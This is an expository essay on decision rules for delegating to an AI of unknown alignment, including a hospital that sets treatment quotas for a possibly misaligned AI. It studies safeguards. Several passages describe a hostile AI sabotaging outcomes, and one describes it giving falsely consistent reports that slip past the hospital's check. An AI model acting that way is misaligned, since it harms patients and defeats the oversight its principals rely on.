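# Worst-Case and Best-Case Criteria for Delegating to an Agent of Unknown Alignment

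## The problem and the decision criteria

Delegation is letting another party act or advise on one's behalf. Economists call the party whose interests count, and who sets the rules, the principal. The party that acts or advises under those rules is the agent. A hospital that takes treatment recommendations from an AI system is a principal, and so is a company headquarters that lets its divisions propose investments. Principals delegate because agents have knowledge or abilities that they lack. But an agent may have aims of its own, and the principal often can't reliably find out whether it does before choosing the rules.

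An aligned (or friendly) agent seeks to maximise the principal's payoff. A misaligned (or hostile) agent may do anything, but theorists usually evaluate it as if it sought to minimise that payoff. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) make this assumption in *Robust Trust*, a study of how far to follow advice from a possibly misaligned AI. They make it because the principal cannot rule out any output from such a system, and they add that they are not predicting active hostility. A rule that withstands deliberate sabotage will also withstand the unforeseen harm that a system with a slightly wrong objective can do.

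Each design the principal might adopt then has a best-case payoff, which it yields if the agent's behavior and all other unknowns turn out as well as possible for the principal, and a worst-case payoff, which it yields if they turn out as badly as possible. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models an AI that helps decide which patients to treat, and defines the two payoffs as the highest and lowest over both the AI's report and the true facts about the patients. Giving the agent more scope usually raises the best-case payoff and lowers the worst-case payoff, and the principal has to pick a design without knowing which will apply.

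### Five rules and an example

Suppose there are three designs: ignore the agent, rely on it for part of the work, or rely on it fully. The table gives the payoffs and the regret, which is the gap between the payoff obtained and the best the principal could have obtained knowing the agent's alignment.

| Design | Payoff, hostile agent | Payoff, friendly agent | Regret, hostile | Regret, friendly |
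|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Half | −3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Full | −8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

*Maximin* chooses the design with the highest worst-case payoff, which is Ignore. The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, whose 1950 theory treats choosing a statistical procedure as a game against an imaginary opponent called "Nature". *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) describes Nature as trying to maximize the statistician's risk. *Maximax* chooses the design with the highest best-case payoff, which is Full.

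The *Hurwicz criterion* maximises η times the worst-case payoff plus (1 − η) times the best-case payoff, where η is a weight from 0 to 1 that the principal picks. Setting η = 1 gives maximin and η = 0 gives maximax. Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in a February 1951 discussion paper for the Cowles Commission. Pettigrew (2020) recounts in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* that Hurwicz meant it for situations in which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. In the example, Ignore scores 0, Half scores 5 − 8η and Full scores 10 − 18η. Full scores highest when η is below 0.5, Half when η is between 0.5 and 0.625, and Ignore when η is above 0.625.

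*Minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 10 for Ignore, 5 for Half and 8 for Full, so the rule picks Half. Most authors credit the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage (1951). Sinn (1980) also credits a 1948 paper by Niehans. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) trace the approach to Wald as well, and describe regret as "money left on the table". That description fits, because the rule counts a missed opportunity as the same kind of loss as a betrayal.

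Under *expected utility*, the Bayesian alternative, the principal assigns a probability p to the agent's being misaligned and maximises the average payoff. The scores are 0, 5 − 8p and 10 − 18p, the same as before with p in place of η. If a misaligned agent is assumed to do its worst, the principal can therefore read η as the probability of misalignment and treat the Hurwicz criterion as maximising expected payoff. Dworczak and Smolin do this, writing α = 1 − η for the probability of alignment. This reading fits less well when there are other unknowns. In Fudenberg and Liang's definition, the worst case combines a lying AI with unfavourable facts about the patients, and the AI's misalignment does not make those facts unfavourable.

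### The payoff plane and the straight line

Each design can be plotted as a point, with its worst-case payoff on the horizontal axis and its best-case payoff on the vertical. The frontier consists of the points where no available design raises one payoff without lowering the other. Its steepness is the best-case gain per unit of worst-case loss. Going from Ignore to Half lowers the worst-case payoff by 3 and raises the best-case payoff by 5, a rate of 5/3. Going from Half to Full lowers the first by 5 and raises the second by 5, a rate of 1. A principal who uses the Hurwicz criterion accepts a worst-case loss whenever this rate exceeds η/(1 − η). That threshold equals 1 at η = 0.5 and 5/3 at η = 0.625, which gives the two switching points found earlier.

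Suppose Half were slightly worse and paid (−4, 5), with the hostile payoff written first. It would then lie midway between Ignore and Full, and its Hurwicz score, 5 − 9η, would be half of Full's. Full beats Half when Full's score is positive, Ignore beats both when it is negative, and all three tie at η = 5/9. No weight makes Half strictly the best choice, even though the design looks reasonable and is only one unit worse than before.

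The principal never needed a special design to reach (−4, 5), since tossing a fair coin between Ignore and Full gives the same pair in expectation. In general, let no reliance yield v whatever the agent does, and let full reliance yield w in the worst case and b in the best. A principal who relies fully with probability q, and otherwise ignores the agent, expects

- v + q(w − v) in the worst case, and
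- v + q(b − v) in the best case.

As q runs from 0 to 1, these pairs trace the straight line from no reliance to full reliance. It makes no difference whether the agent sees how the coin lands, because the agent has no influence when it lands on "ignore". Sending a randomly chosen fraction q of the cases to the agent has the same average effect.

Random assignment can therefore always reach any point on the straight line. A tradeoff is "forced linear" if no design lies above that line. The original Half lies above it. A coin with a 3/8 chance of full reliance has the same worst case, −3, but its best case is only 3.75, compared with Half's 5. To beat the coin, a design has to reduce a hostile agent's harm by a larger fraction than it reduces a friendly agent's help. Limits that cut both by the same fraction do no better than random assignment.

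The results of flipping a coin between two *partial* designs are harder to predict. If a hostile agent has to act before the coin lands, it cannot tailor its sabotage to the design chosen, so the worst case of the mixture may be better than the average of the two worst cases. A friendly agent in the same position cannot tailor its help either, so the best case may be lower than the average of the two best cases.

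On a straight frontier, the rules lead to very different choices. Fudenberg and Liang point out that principals who weight the two payoffs linearly find their optimum at a corner of the frontier, and the only corners of a straight frontier are its ends. A Hurwicz principal therefore jumps from Full to Ignore as η passes 5/9. A minimax-regret principal chooses a point between them. Relying fully with probability q leaves a regret of 8q if the agent is hostile and 10(1 − q) if it is friendly. Since the first rises with q and the second falls, the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at q = 5/9, with a regret of about 4.4 in either case.

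The fraction 5/9 appears twice because, if full reliance can lose L and can gain G, the weight at which the Hurwicz choice switches and the probability of full reliance under minimax regret are both G/(G + L). *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives the general explanation by treating minimax regret as a zero-sum game in which Nature chooses a probability distribution over the possible truths to maximise the principal's regret. If the game has an equilibrium, the principal's minimax regret choice is also the best choice for someone who believes Nature's distribution, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. In the example, this prior puts 5/9 on a hostile agent. That is the only belief under which every probability of full reliance is equally good, and so the only one under which a Bayesian would be content with a probability between 0 and 1.

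This seems to clash with *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which presents a case where no assignment of probabilities leads to the minimax regret choice. The difference depends on whether the principal can randomise. Suppose Half has payoffs (−4.2, 5), a point just below the line. Its largest regret is 5, still the lowest of the three options, yet for every value of p either Ignore or Full has a higher expected payoff. A principal who cannot randomise will therefore choose Half by minimax regret, even though no belief justifies it. If randomising is allowed, minimax regret selects the mixture at 5/9 instead, and some belief does support that choice.

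### What each rule gives up

The mathematician John Milnor compared the rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum published in 1954. He listed formal conditions that a reasonable ranking of options might satisfy, and each of the rules breaks at least one. In his tables, the rows are options and the columns are the possible truths, or states.

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | What the axiom requires |
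|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state leaves the ranking alone |
| Hurwicz with η below 1, including maximax | Column linearity and convexity | As above; and a coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either |
| Minimax regret | Row adjunction | Adding a new option leaves the ranking of the old ones alone |
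| Expected utility with equal probabilities | Column duplication | Splitting a state into two identical ones leaves the ranking alone |

Expected utility with unequal probabilities violates a different axiom, symmetry, which requires that the labels of the states not matter. A Bayesian violates it deliberately, because some states are likelier than others.

To test column linearity on the example, suppose an insurer pays the principal 20 if the agent turns out hostile. The payoffs become (20, 0) for Ignore, (17, 5) for Half and (12, 10) for Full. The lowest payoffs are now 0, 5 and 10, so the maximin choice changes from Ignore to Full, even though the insurance payment does not depend on the design. Under minimax regret, the payment cancels out and the choice remains Half.

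The Hurwicz criterion can violate convexity. Suppose exactly one of two agents is aligned, and relying on that agent yields 1 while relying on the other yields 0. With η = 1/4, the criterion scores each agent at 3/4. Tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value of 1/2 in either state, so it scores 1/2, and the principal must rank the toss below both of its possible results. A defender can reply that an optimist enjoys the prospect of the full prize, which the coin toss reduces, but this describes wishful thinking more than it justifies it.

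#### Maximin and the neglected upside

The common complaint about maximin is that it disregards gains. If Full could lose only a millionth of a unit and gain a billion, maximin would still select Ignore. In a delegation problem, a principal following maximin therefore never uses the agent unless some design loses nothing in the hostile case.

Pessimism is reasonable against a true opponent, who will look for the weakest point. Delegation lies between that case and a gamble on the weather, because a misaligned agent may well act like an opponent, but no opponent chose whether the agent would be misaligned. Pessimism about how a misaligned agent behaves is therefore easier to defend than pessimism about whether the agent is misaligned. The Hurwicz weight separates these two kinds of pessimism, which maximin combines.

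The formal case for maximin also has a gap in this kind of problem. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that Milnor's axioms, with one addition, single out maximin only if the ranges of possible payoffs in the different states overlap. If every possible payoff in the bad state is worse than every possible payoff in the good one, a rule that ignores the bad state satisfies the same axioms. Sharing a single value is not enough overlap, and in the running example the hostile payoffs (−8 to 0) and the friendly payoffs (0 to 10) share only 0. If no other payoffs are possible, the axioms are compatible with both always choosing Full and always choosing Ignore.

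A milder fix keeps the priority on the worst case and uses the favourable case to break ties. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) develops this rule for a sender who chooses what information to reveal. In its example, a prosecutor faces a judge, and the defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3 and sets the sentence according to the probability of a felony given guilt. The prosecutor wants long sentences and expects to be the judge's only source of information, but fears that a hostile witness may appear.

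Suppose sentences run from 2 to 10 years. Revealing everything yields an expected 3 years with or without the witness. Revealing only whether the defendant is innocent also guarantees 3 years, since the worst the witness can do is disclose the rest, and it yields 5 years if no witness comes. The policy that is best without a witness mixes some innocent defendants in with the guilty and yields 7.5 years. But it leaves the judge exactly at the threshold for conviction, so a small disclosure by the witness can make acquittal almost certain, and the policy guarantees nothing. Maximin ranks the first two policies equally, even though the second is never worse and sometimes better, and the tie-breaking rule picks the second. Dworczak and Pavan also show that, under fairly permissive conditions, a weighted sum of the two payoffs leads to the same policies once the weight on the worst case is large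 enough.

*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) applies the same order of priorities to games in which players don't know one another's types. The best-case tiebreak doesn't affect the choice in the three-design example, because Ignore alone has the highest worst case. It matters when a design lets the agent help without lowering the payoff in the hostile case. A tiny drop in the worst case can reverse the ranking. A design with payoffs (0, 10) beats Ignore, but one with payoffs (−0.001, 10) loses to it.

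#### Minimax regret and the menu

The choice under minimax regret depends on which options are available, including those the principal does not choose. Suppose the options are Ignore at (0, 0) and a design called Cautious at (−4, 3). The largest regret is 3 for Ignore and 4 for Cautious, so the principal ignores the agent. If a third option, Full, is added at (−8, 10), the most that a friendly agent could deliver rises from 3 to 10. The largest regrets become 10 for Ignore, 7 for Cautious and 8 for Full, so the principal switches from Ignore to Cautious.

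Worse, minimax regret can produce a cycle when options are compared in pairs. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* gives an example in which the rule ranks y above x, z above y and x above z. Such a cycle requires at least three states. If the only two states are a hostile agent and a friendly one, minimax regret selects whichever of two options has the higher total payoff across the states, and ranking by totals cannot produce a cycle.

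One reply is that the extra option carries information, because once Full is possible, the principal knows that ignoring a friendly agent forgoes 10 units instead of 3, and it seems fair for that to count. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and uses such reversals to define ambiguity, so that sensitivity to the menu becomes the observable sign that a decision maker lacks firm probabilities. Another reply, which fits delegation well, is that when the menu consists of every rule the principal could set, the problem fixes the menu and nobody can add options arbitrarily. The example also depends partly on the ban on randomizing, since Cautious lies below the line from Ignore to Full and a fair coin toss between those two would give (−4, 5). These replies are much weaker if the agent can influence the menu, because a hostile agent could then steer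 the principal by making available a design that the principal will never adopt.

#### Hurwicz and the cases in between

The Hurwicz criterion depends only on a design's best and worst outcomes. If there are a hundred possible kinds of agent, a design that yields 1 with ninety-nine of them and 0 with the last gets the same score, 1 − η, as a design that yields 1 with only one kind and 0 with the rest.

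This indifference follows from conditions that look harmless. Hurwicz proved a first version in 1951, and Arrow and Hurwicz later gave a cleaner one in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. The conditions are that the ranking is transitive, that an option at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, that relabeling the states does not change the ranking, and that merging two states does not change it either if each option has the same payoff in both. Pettigrew's version of the proof takes a few lines. Here (m, x, M) denotes an option with three possible payoffs, listed from lowest to highest.

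1. Compare (m, m, M) with (M, M, m). Neither option distinguishes the first two states, so merge them. What remains is (m, M) against (M, m), which differ only in their labels, so the two options are equally good.
2. Relabelling turns (M, M, m) into (m, M, M). Hence (m, m, M) and (m, M, M) are equally good.
3. The option (m, x, M) is at least as good as the one and no better than the other in every state. It must be exactly as good as both, whatever x is.

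Denoeux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, takes the theorem as a strong argument for the Hurwicz criterion. Pettigrew likes the approach but has come to think that considering only the best and worst cases is too restrictive, and notes that the axioms come close to contradiction. Step 2 implies that (m, M, M) is no better than (m, m, M), although the first option is better in one state and worse in none.

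If an agent may do anything, the best and worst cases are at least well defined, whereas the principal would have to invent any list of intermediate cases. This is a reason to use the Hurwicz criterion, which considers only the extremes, but it weakens as the principal learns more about the agent. For example, a headquarters that knows its divisions tend to favour large projects has information about the intermediate cases that the criterion does not use.

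#### Expected utility and the missing probability

A Bayesian avoids all of these problems but has to name p. Sinn complains that Savage's later theory of subjective probability, the standard foundation for expected utility, requires people to have probabilities without specifying which. Sinn recommends equal probabilities under complete ignorance. This old idea, often called the Laplace rule, gives an answer that depends on how finely one divides the states. With one hostile state and one friendly state, each at 1/2, Half and Full tie at an expected payoff of 1. If we divide the hostile state in two, say by whether there is life on Mars (the distinction Denoeux uses), and give each of the three states 1/3, the probability of a hostile agent rises to 2/3 and Ignore has the highest expected payoff.

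Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this objection proves too much. Building on the contradiction just described, Gustafsson shows that no rule can combine indifference to the splitting of states with transitivity, symmetry between states, independence of added options, and a preference for whatever is better in some state and worse in none. Maximin and Hurwicz avoid sensitivity to splitting only by giving up this preference. Minimax regret gives up independence of added options as well.

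In practice, the case for a non-Bayesian approach depends on whether the principal has any evidence about p. Guo and Shmaya recommend such an approach to principals who face a problem for the first time, or who handle many problems but can learn little about one from another. A principal with a long record of similar agents has less reason to use it.

### Sets of probabilities

A decision maker who can't settle on a single probability may still be able to give a range. For such cases, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maximin expected utility in 1989. Under this rule, the decision maker holds a set of probability distributions and chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest. The rule reduces to maximin if the set contains every distribution, and to expected utility if it contains just one. Its characteristic axiom, certainty independence, requires that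 mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) compares the axioms with those for the corresponding regret rule, which minimises the largest *expected* regret over the set, and extends that rule by giving more credible distributions more weight.

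The α-maxmin rule extends maximin expected utility as Hurwicz's criterion extends maximin, by also counting the best case. It scores each design as η times its lowest expected payoff over the set of probabilities plus (1 − η) times its highest. Suppose the principal choosing among the original three designs thinks the probability of misalignment is between 0.3 and 0.6. Maximin expected utility evaluates every design at 0.6, where Ignore scores 0, Half 0.2 and Full −0.8, so it picks Half. The α-maxmin rule with η = 0.5 gives Half 1.4 and Full 1.9, so it picks Full. These scores equal the expected payoffs at p = 0.45, the midpoint of the range. When there are only two states and no design does better with a hostile agent than with a friendly one, the rule always ranks designs as a Bayesian with a single probability in the range would.

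## An AI that allocates treatment under a quota

The payoffs in the three-design example were assumed. Fudenberg and Liang derive theirs from a decision problem, which shows where the exchange rate between best-case gains and worst-case losses comes from. They circulated the model in September 2025 and revised it in April and June 2026, adding a quota that changes the shape of the frontier.

### The model

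A hospital, the principal, can give patients a risky treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating a patient whom the treatment harms, and 0 for not treating. The patients fall into groups, such as age brackets, and the hospital knows from past data what share p of each group would benefit, but not which patients. Without more information, its best policy is to treat nobody in a group where p is below 1/2, for a payoff of 0, and everybody in a group where p is above 1/2, for a payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

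An AI might do better by using further records, such as genomic markers, medical images and clinical notes. The hospital doesn't know how these records relate to the success of the treatment, so it can't check whether the AI has picked the right patients. But it can count how many patients the AI treats, so it sets a quota r for each group, the exact fraction the AI must treat, and lets the AI choose the patients. Fudenberg and Liang point out that regulators already work this way in employment and lending, where they treat a group's selection or approval rate as a sign that a case needs a closer look.

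The hospital commits to its quotas first. The AI, which knows how the records relate to benefit, then chooses the patients. For now, the records may be anything from useless to perfectly revealing, and the hospital does not restrict them. The next section covers limits on the AI's information as a separate tool.

### Where the exchange rate comes from

Let m be the fraction of the group that receives the treatment and benefits from it. The treatment then harms a fraction r − m of the group, and the payoff is m − (r − m) = 2m − r. Since the hospital has fixed r, the AI can affect the payoff only through m.

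An aligned AI makes m as large as it can, which is the smaller of r and p. A misaligned AI tries to make m zero by treating only people whom the treatment harms, but they make up only 1 − p of the group. If the quota r is larger than this, the remaining r − (1 − p) places have to go to people who benefit.

Take a group with p = 4/9, which we can picture as nine patients of whom four would benefit.

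| Quota r | Payoff, misaligned AI | Payoff, aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/9 | −2/9 | 2/9 |
| 4/9 | −4/9 | 4/9 |
| 5/9 | −5/9 | 3/9 |
| 1 | −1/9 | −1/9 |

Up to a quota of four patients, each extra place gives an aligned AI one more success and a misaligned AI one more failure. The worst-case payoff is −r and the best-case payoff is r, so the frontier has slope −1. A fifth place still lowers the worst-case payoff, but it lowers the best-case payoff too, because an aligned AI has already treated every patient who benefits. At r = 1 the AI must treat everyone, so the hospital gets −1/9 whether or not the AI is aligned, which is worse than treating nobody. No quota above 4/9 is worth setting, so full reliance means r = 4/9 and no reliance means r = 0.

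If p = 7/10, seven of every ten patients would benefit from treatment. Without the AI, the hospital treats all ten, and the payoff pair is (0.4, 0.4). Full reliance means a quota of seven. An aligned AI treats the seven who benefit, for a payoff of 0.7. A misaligned AI treats the three whom the treatment harms, but must fill the other four places with patients who benefit, so its payoff is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Full reliance therefore yields (0.1, 0.7), which is 0.3 below no reliance in the worst case and 0.3 above it in the best. A quota of 0.85 yields (0.25, 0.55), halfway between full reliance and no reliance.

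The two groups work the same way. The hospital has a default, which is to treat nobody or everybody, and the quota lets the AI depart from it for a certain number of patients. If the default is to treat nobody, each departure gains or loses 1. If the default is to treat everybody, withholding treatment saves 1 when the treatment would have harmed the patient and forgoes 1 when it would have helped. The slope is −1 because each departure can gain or lose the same amount under either default. The largest number of departures worth allowing, s, is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Full reliance yields s more than no reliance in the best case and s less in the worst.

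To see that no quota does better than this line, add the two payoffs together. When p is at most 1/2, there are three ranges to check:

- If r is at most p, the payoffs are −r and r, and the sum is 0.
- If r is between p and 1 − p, they are −r and 2p − r, and the sum is 2(p − r), which is never positive.
- If r is above 1 − p, they are 2p + r − 2 and 2p − r, and the sum is 2(2p − 1), which is never positive either.

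So the best-case and worst-case payoffs never sum to more than 0, which is twice the payoff of no reliance. Twice the no-reliance payoff is also the bound when p is above 1/2. Choosing among several quotas at random can't push the sum above the bound, because an average of sums within the bound is also within it. Fudenberg and Liang's own proof also covers restricted records. It encloses the possible payoff pairs with three inequalities, and the diagonal one reduces to this bound when the records are unrestricted.

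### Adding groups

The hospital's total payoff is the average over its groups, weighted by size. Fudenberg and Liang use three age groups as their example:

| Age | p | No reliance | Full reliance, misaligned AI | Full reliance, aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the groups are equally large. The hospital gets about 0.13 without the AI, and between −0.15 and 0.41 if it relies on the AI for every group. Relying on the AI for the youngest group alone would lower the worst-case payoff by 0.15 and raise the best-case payoff by the same amount. The change would be 0.10 each way for the middle group and 0.03 for the oldest. Because the possible loss equals the possible gain in every group, adding groups in any order moves the two payoffs along the same straight line. Choosing which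 groups to trust the AI with therefore gives the hospital no combination of worst-case and best-case payoffs that it couldn't get by tossing a weighted coin to decide between full reliance and none.

That conclusion depends on harm and benefit being equally large. Suppose a harmful treatment yields −2 and a useful one still yields 1, and compare a group with p = 0.1 to one with p = 0.9. In the low group the default is to treat nobody, and full reliance on the AI yields −0.2 in the worst case and 0.1 in the best, an exchange rate of 1/2. In the high group the default is to treat everybody, which yields 0.7, and full reliance yields 0.6 in the worst case and 0.9 in the best, an exchange rate of 2. The rate is higher there because the AI is choosing whom to spare, and sparing someone the treatment would harm avoids a loss of 2, while sparing someone it would help forgoes a benefit of only 1.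 If the groups are equally large, relying on the AI only in the high group gains 0.10 in the best case for a worst-case loss of 0.05. Randomizing between full reliance in both groups and none would gain only 0.05 for the same loss. This fits Fudenberg and Liang's remark that with unequal payoffs each group's frontier remains a straight line, while the combined frontier is made of several straight pieces.

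### What the criteria recommend

With equal stakes, the Hurwicz score of full reliance in any group is the no-reliance payoff plus (1 − 2η)s. In every group, the second term is positive when η is below 1/2 and negative when it is above. The hospital therefore delegates fully in every group or in none, and Fudenberg and Liang write in the April 2026 version that no intermediate choice strictly improves on the two extremes. With p = 4/9 and η = 5/8, for instance, full reliance scores −1/9 and the hospital ignores the AI. If the hospital reads η as the probability of misalignment, it relies fully on the AI in every group at 49% and in none at 51%. This sharp switch is uncomfortable because few principals could tell those two probabilities apart.

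Minimax regret gives a more moderate answer. Fudenberg and Liang don't use this criterion, so the results here are calculated from their model, using the two extreme cases. In the group with p = 4/9, a hospital that knew the AI was misaligned would set r = 0 and get 0, so a quota of r has a regret of r. A hospital that knew the AI was aligned would set r = 4/9, so the regret is 4/9 − r. Both regrets equal 2/9 at r = 2/9, half the full-reliance quota. In general, r = p/2 when p is at most 1/2. In the group with p = 7/10, the rule sets r = 0.85, with a regret of 0.15. Partly informative records don't change these answers, because at these quotas they never produce a larger regret than the two extremes do.

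When one AI serves several groups, minimax regret determines the total amount of reliance on it but not how to divide that reliance among the groups. This is because the AI is aligned in all the groups or in none, so the regrets add up across them. One solution is to go halfway from no reliance to full reliance in each of the three age groups. Another is to rely fully on the AI for the two older groups and for about one in twenty people in the youngest.

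#### Treating a fraction when data leave a range

Half measures of this kind also appear in the statistics of treatment choice. Statisticians call an effect *partially identified* when the available kind of data, however plentiful, can only place it within a range. Suppose the average effect of treating everyone lies somewhere between −L and G. Treating a fraction of the population is then like relying on an agent with probability equal to that fraction, and the minimax-regret fraction is again G/(G + L). *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) credits Charles Manski and Stoye with the optimal rules for this setting, in which the principal knows the distribution of the data and is uncertain only about where in the range the effect lies.

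The hospital's problem has this form if we think of handing the group to the AI as the treatment. For p = 4/9, the treatment's effect lies between −4/9 and 4/9. This range is symmetric about zero, so the fraction is one half.

Real principals must estimate the range from a limited sample. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, look for minimax regret rules in this setting. According to *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, their paper and a few related ones have made progress on exact solutions by assuming that the set of possible truths is convex and symmetric about its centre. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, average the square of the regret, which penalises large regrets more heavily. Their best rule always treats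 a fraction of the population, however precise the estimate, and the fraction moves towards 1/2 as the range widens. A hospital with no evidence about the AI's alignment also arrives at 1/2.

The comparison makes the half quota look better than it is in one respect. Treating half the patients with an ordinary drug also teaches the principal whether the drug works. An AI's early results are weaker evidence, since a misaligned AI could choose well until the hospital raises the quota. Fudenberg and Liang's model has only one round and doesn't include learning. They suggest a version with repeated decisions, in which delegating early would provide information about the AI's alignment but risk early harm.

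### What the quota buys

Without the quota, a misaligned AI can treat everyone whom the treatment harms and nobody else. The worst case becomes −(1 − p), while the best case stays at p. For p = 4/9 the worst case falls from −4/9 to −5/9, and for p = 7/10 it falls from 0.1 to −0.3. The quota therefore raises the worst case by |2p − 1|. It makes no difference in an evenly split group, where a misaligned AI treats exactly the half that the treatment harms with or without it. In the over-75 group, where only one patient in ten benefits, the quota raises the worst case from −0.9 to −0.1, and the best case is 0.1 either way.

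The exchange rate is also worse without a quota. It is p/(1 − p) when p is at most 1/2 and (1 − p)/p when p is larger, which gives 4/5 for the youngest group, 3/7 for the middle one and 1/9 for the oldest. A Hurwicz hospital would then rely on the AI only in groups where η is below both p and 1 − p. Since the groups no longer share a rate, the combined frontier bends, and it becomes worthwhile to trust the AI in some groups but not others. But the bent frontier lies below the quota's straight one everywhere except at the no-reliance end. Beating the coin is therefore not always a good sign, since a design may do so only because full reliance has become so dangerous.

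In groups where the default is to treat, the quota also has to set a minimum. Suppose the hospital caps treatment at 70% in the group with p = 7/10 but lets the AI treat fewer. A misaligned AI would then treat only the three patients in ten whom the treatment harms, which gives a value of −0.3, the same as with no quota. Where p is at most 1/2, a cap is enough because the risk there is that the AI treats too many patients.

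#### When the AI reports instead of choosing

The September 2025 version of Fudenberg and Liang has no quota, and the AI does not choose patients directly. The hospital gives the AI an attribute that splits the group in two, and decides how large each part is. The AI reports how likely the treatment is to succeed in each part, and the hospital treats any part with a reported chance of at least 1/2. The reports must average to p, because the hospital would notice if they didn't. To get a fraction x of the group treated, the AI must therefore claim that at least x/2 of the group benefits, so it can get at most a fraction 2p of the group treated.

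For p below 1/3 or above 2/3, this consistency check limits the AI as much as the quota does, and the frontier is the same. Between these values, the check leaves a gap. For example, when p = 2/5, the AI can get at most 4/5 of the group treated. If the attribute picks out a fraction q below 1/5, the rest of the group is too large for the AI to have it treated, and the payoff pair is (−q, q). Once q reaches 1/5, a misaligned AI can direct the treatment to the larger part instead.

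Suppose q = 2/5 and the attribute picks out exactly the patients who benefit. The misaligned AI reports that none of them would, and that the other 3/5 of the group benefits with probability 2/3. The overall average is still the correct 2/5, so the hospital notices nothing. It treats the other 3/5, the treatment harms all of those patients, and the payoff is −3/5, compared with 2/5 under an aligned AI.

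The frontier therefore runs from (0, 0) through (−1/5, 1/5), which Fudenberg and Liang call the hedge point, to (−3/5, 2/5). For each unit the hospital gains in the best case, it gives up one unit in the worst case up to the hedge point and two units beyond it. A Hurwicz hospital relies fully on the AI if η is below 1/3, chooses the hedge point if η is between 1/3 and 1/2, and ignores the AI if η is above 1/2. The hedge point is better than a coin toss between the two ends, which has a best case of only 2/15 when its worst case is also −1/5.

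With a quota, full reliance at p = 2/5 yields (−2/5, 2/5), and the straight line from (0, 0) to that point passes through the hedge point. So the quota helps only those who want to go further than the hedge point. A minimax-regret hospital gains nothing from it here, because it chooses (−1/5, 1/5) under both versions. In the June 2026 version, Fudenberg and Liang explain why reporting can't do better than a quota in general. The hospital can set its quota to whatever fraction of a group a report would lead it to treat, and a misaligned AI then can't affect how many patients are treated. They also prove that controlling the size of each part adds nothing once the hospital has a quota.

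They conclude that the quota limits how far the AI can influence the outcome, but that it doesn't make delegation any safer per unit of gain as long as the records are unrestricted.

### Separating the AI from the facts

One earlier objection to reading η as the probability of misalignment is that the worst case also assumes unfavourable facts, which misalignment doesn't cause.

The objection is weaker than it looks when there is a quota and the records are unrestricted. A misaligned AI does the most harm when the records reveal exactly who benefits, because it needs this knowledge to pick the wrong patients. An aligned AI also does the most good under this condition. Fudenberg and Liang's proof uses the same relation between records and benefits to reach both the best and worst cases of full reliance, so the facts need not change with the AI's alignment. The model does assume that the records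 are as informative as possible.

If the records contain no information about which patients would benefit, either kind of AI can only fill the quota as if at random. With p = 4/9 and r = 4/9, a randomly chosen patient is slightly more likely to suffer than to benefit, and the expected payoff is −4/81, or about −0.05.

| | Records reveal who benefits | Records reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 4/9 | −4/81 |
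| Misaligned AI | −4/9 | −4/81 |

Suppose each column has probability 1/2, whatever the AI's alignment. Full reliance then yields −20/81 on average with a misaligned AI and 16/81 with an aligned one. Smaller quotas shrink both numbers in proportion, so the frontier stays straight. The exchange rate drops from 1 to 4/5, and the Hurwicz choice switches at η = 4/9. If the records have less than a one-in-ten chance of being informative, giving a quota even to an AI that is certainly aligned isn't worthwhile. An AI too weak to interpret the records would have the same effect as uninformative records.

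An appendix to the September 2025 version, where there is no quota, separates the two in another way. Fudenberg and Liang let Nature, which settles how the records relate to benefit, be hostile with probability β whether or not the AI is aligned. They consider a single group with p below 1/3. At full reliance the hospital gets p if Nature and the AI are both friendly and −p if both are hostile. The mixed cases both yield 0:

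- A hostile Nature facing an aligned AI makes the records useless. The AI reports this and the hospital treats nobody.
- A friendly Nature facing a misaligned AI arranges for the attribute to pick out people who benefit. Those are the only people the AI could get treated, so the worst it can do is report that the records are useless.

The frontier is then a straight line from (0, 0) to (−βp, (1 − β)p), where the first payoff now assumes the AI is certain to be misaligned and the second assumes it is certain to be aligned. The exchange rate is (1 − β)/β, and a hospital using the Hurwicz criterion relies on the AI whenever η, the weight on misalignment, is below 1 − β. At β = 1/4, that threshold is 3/4. Doubts about the facts can therefore change the exchange rate greatly in either direction, but the frontier stays straight in both calculations.

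Fudenberg and Liang leave a fuller separation to future work in the 2026 versions, and in the June version they suggest using the α-maxmin rule for it. They also leave open the case of a partly aligned AI, whose objective mixes the principal's payoff with some other goal, and ask whether the frontier would then begin to curve.

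## The same AI with limits on its information

A quota limits how many patients the AI treats, but the AI can still use everything in the records to choose those patients. Each unit of best-case gain then comes with one unit of worst-case loss. Fudenberg and Liang improve on this rate by also letting the hospital choose which records the AI sees.

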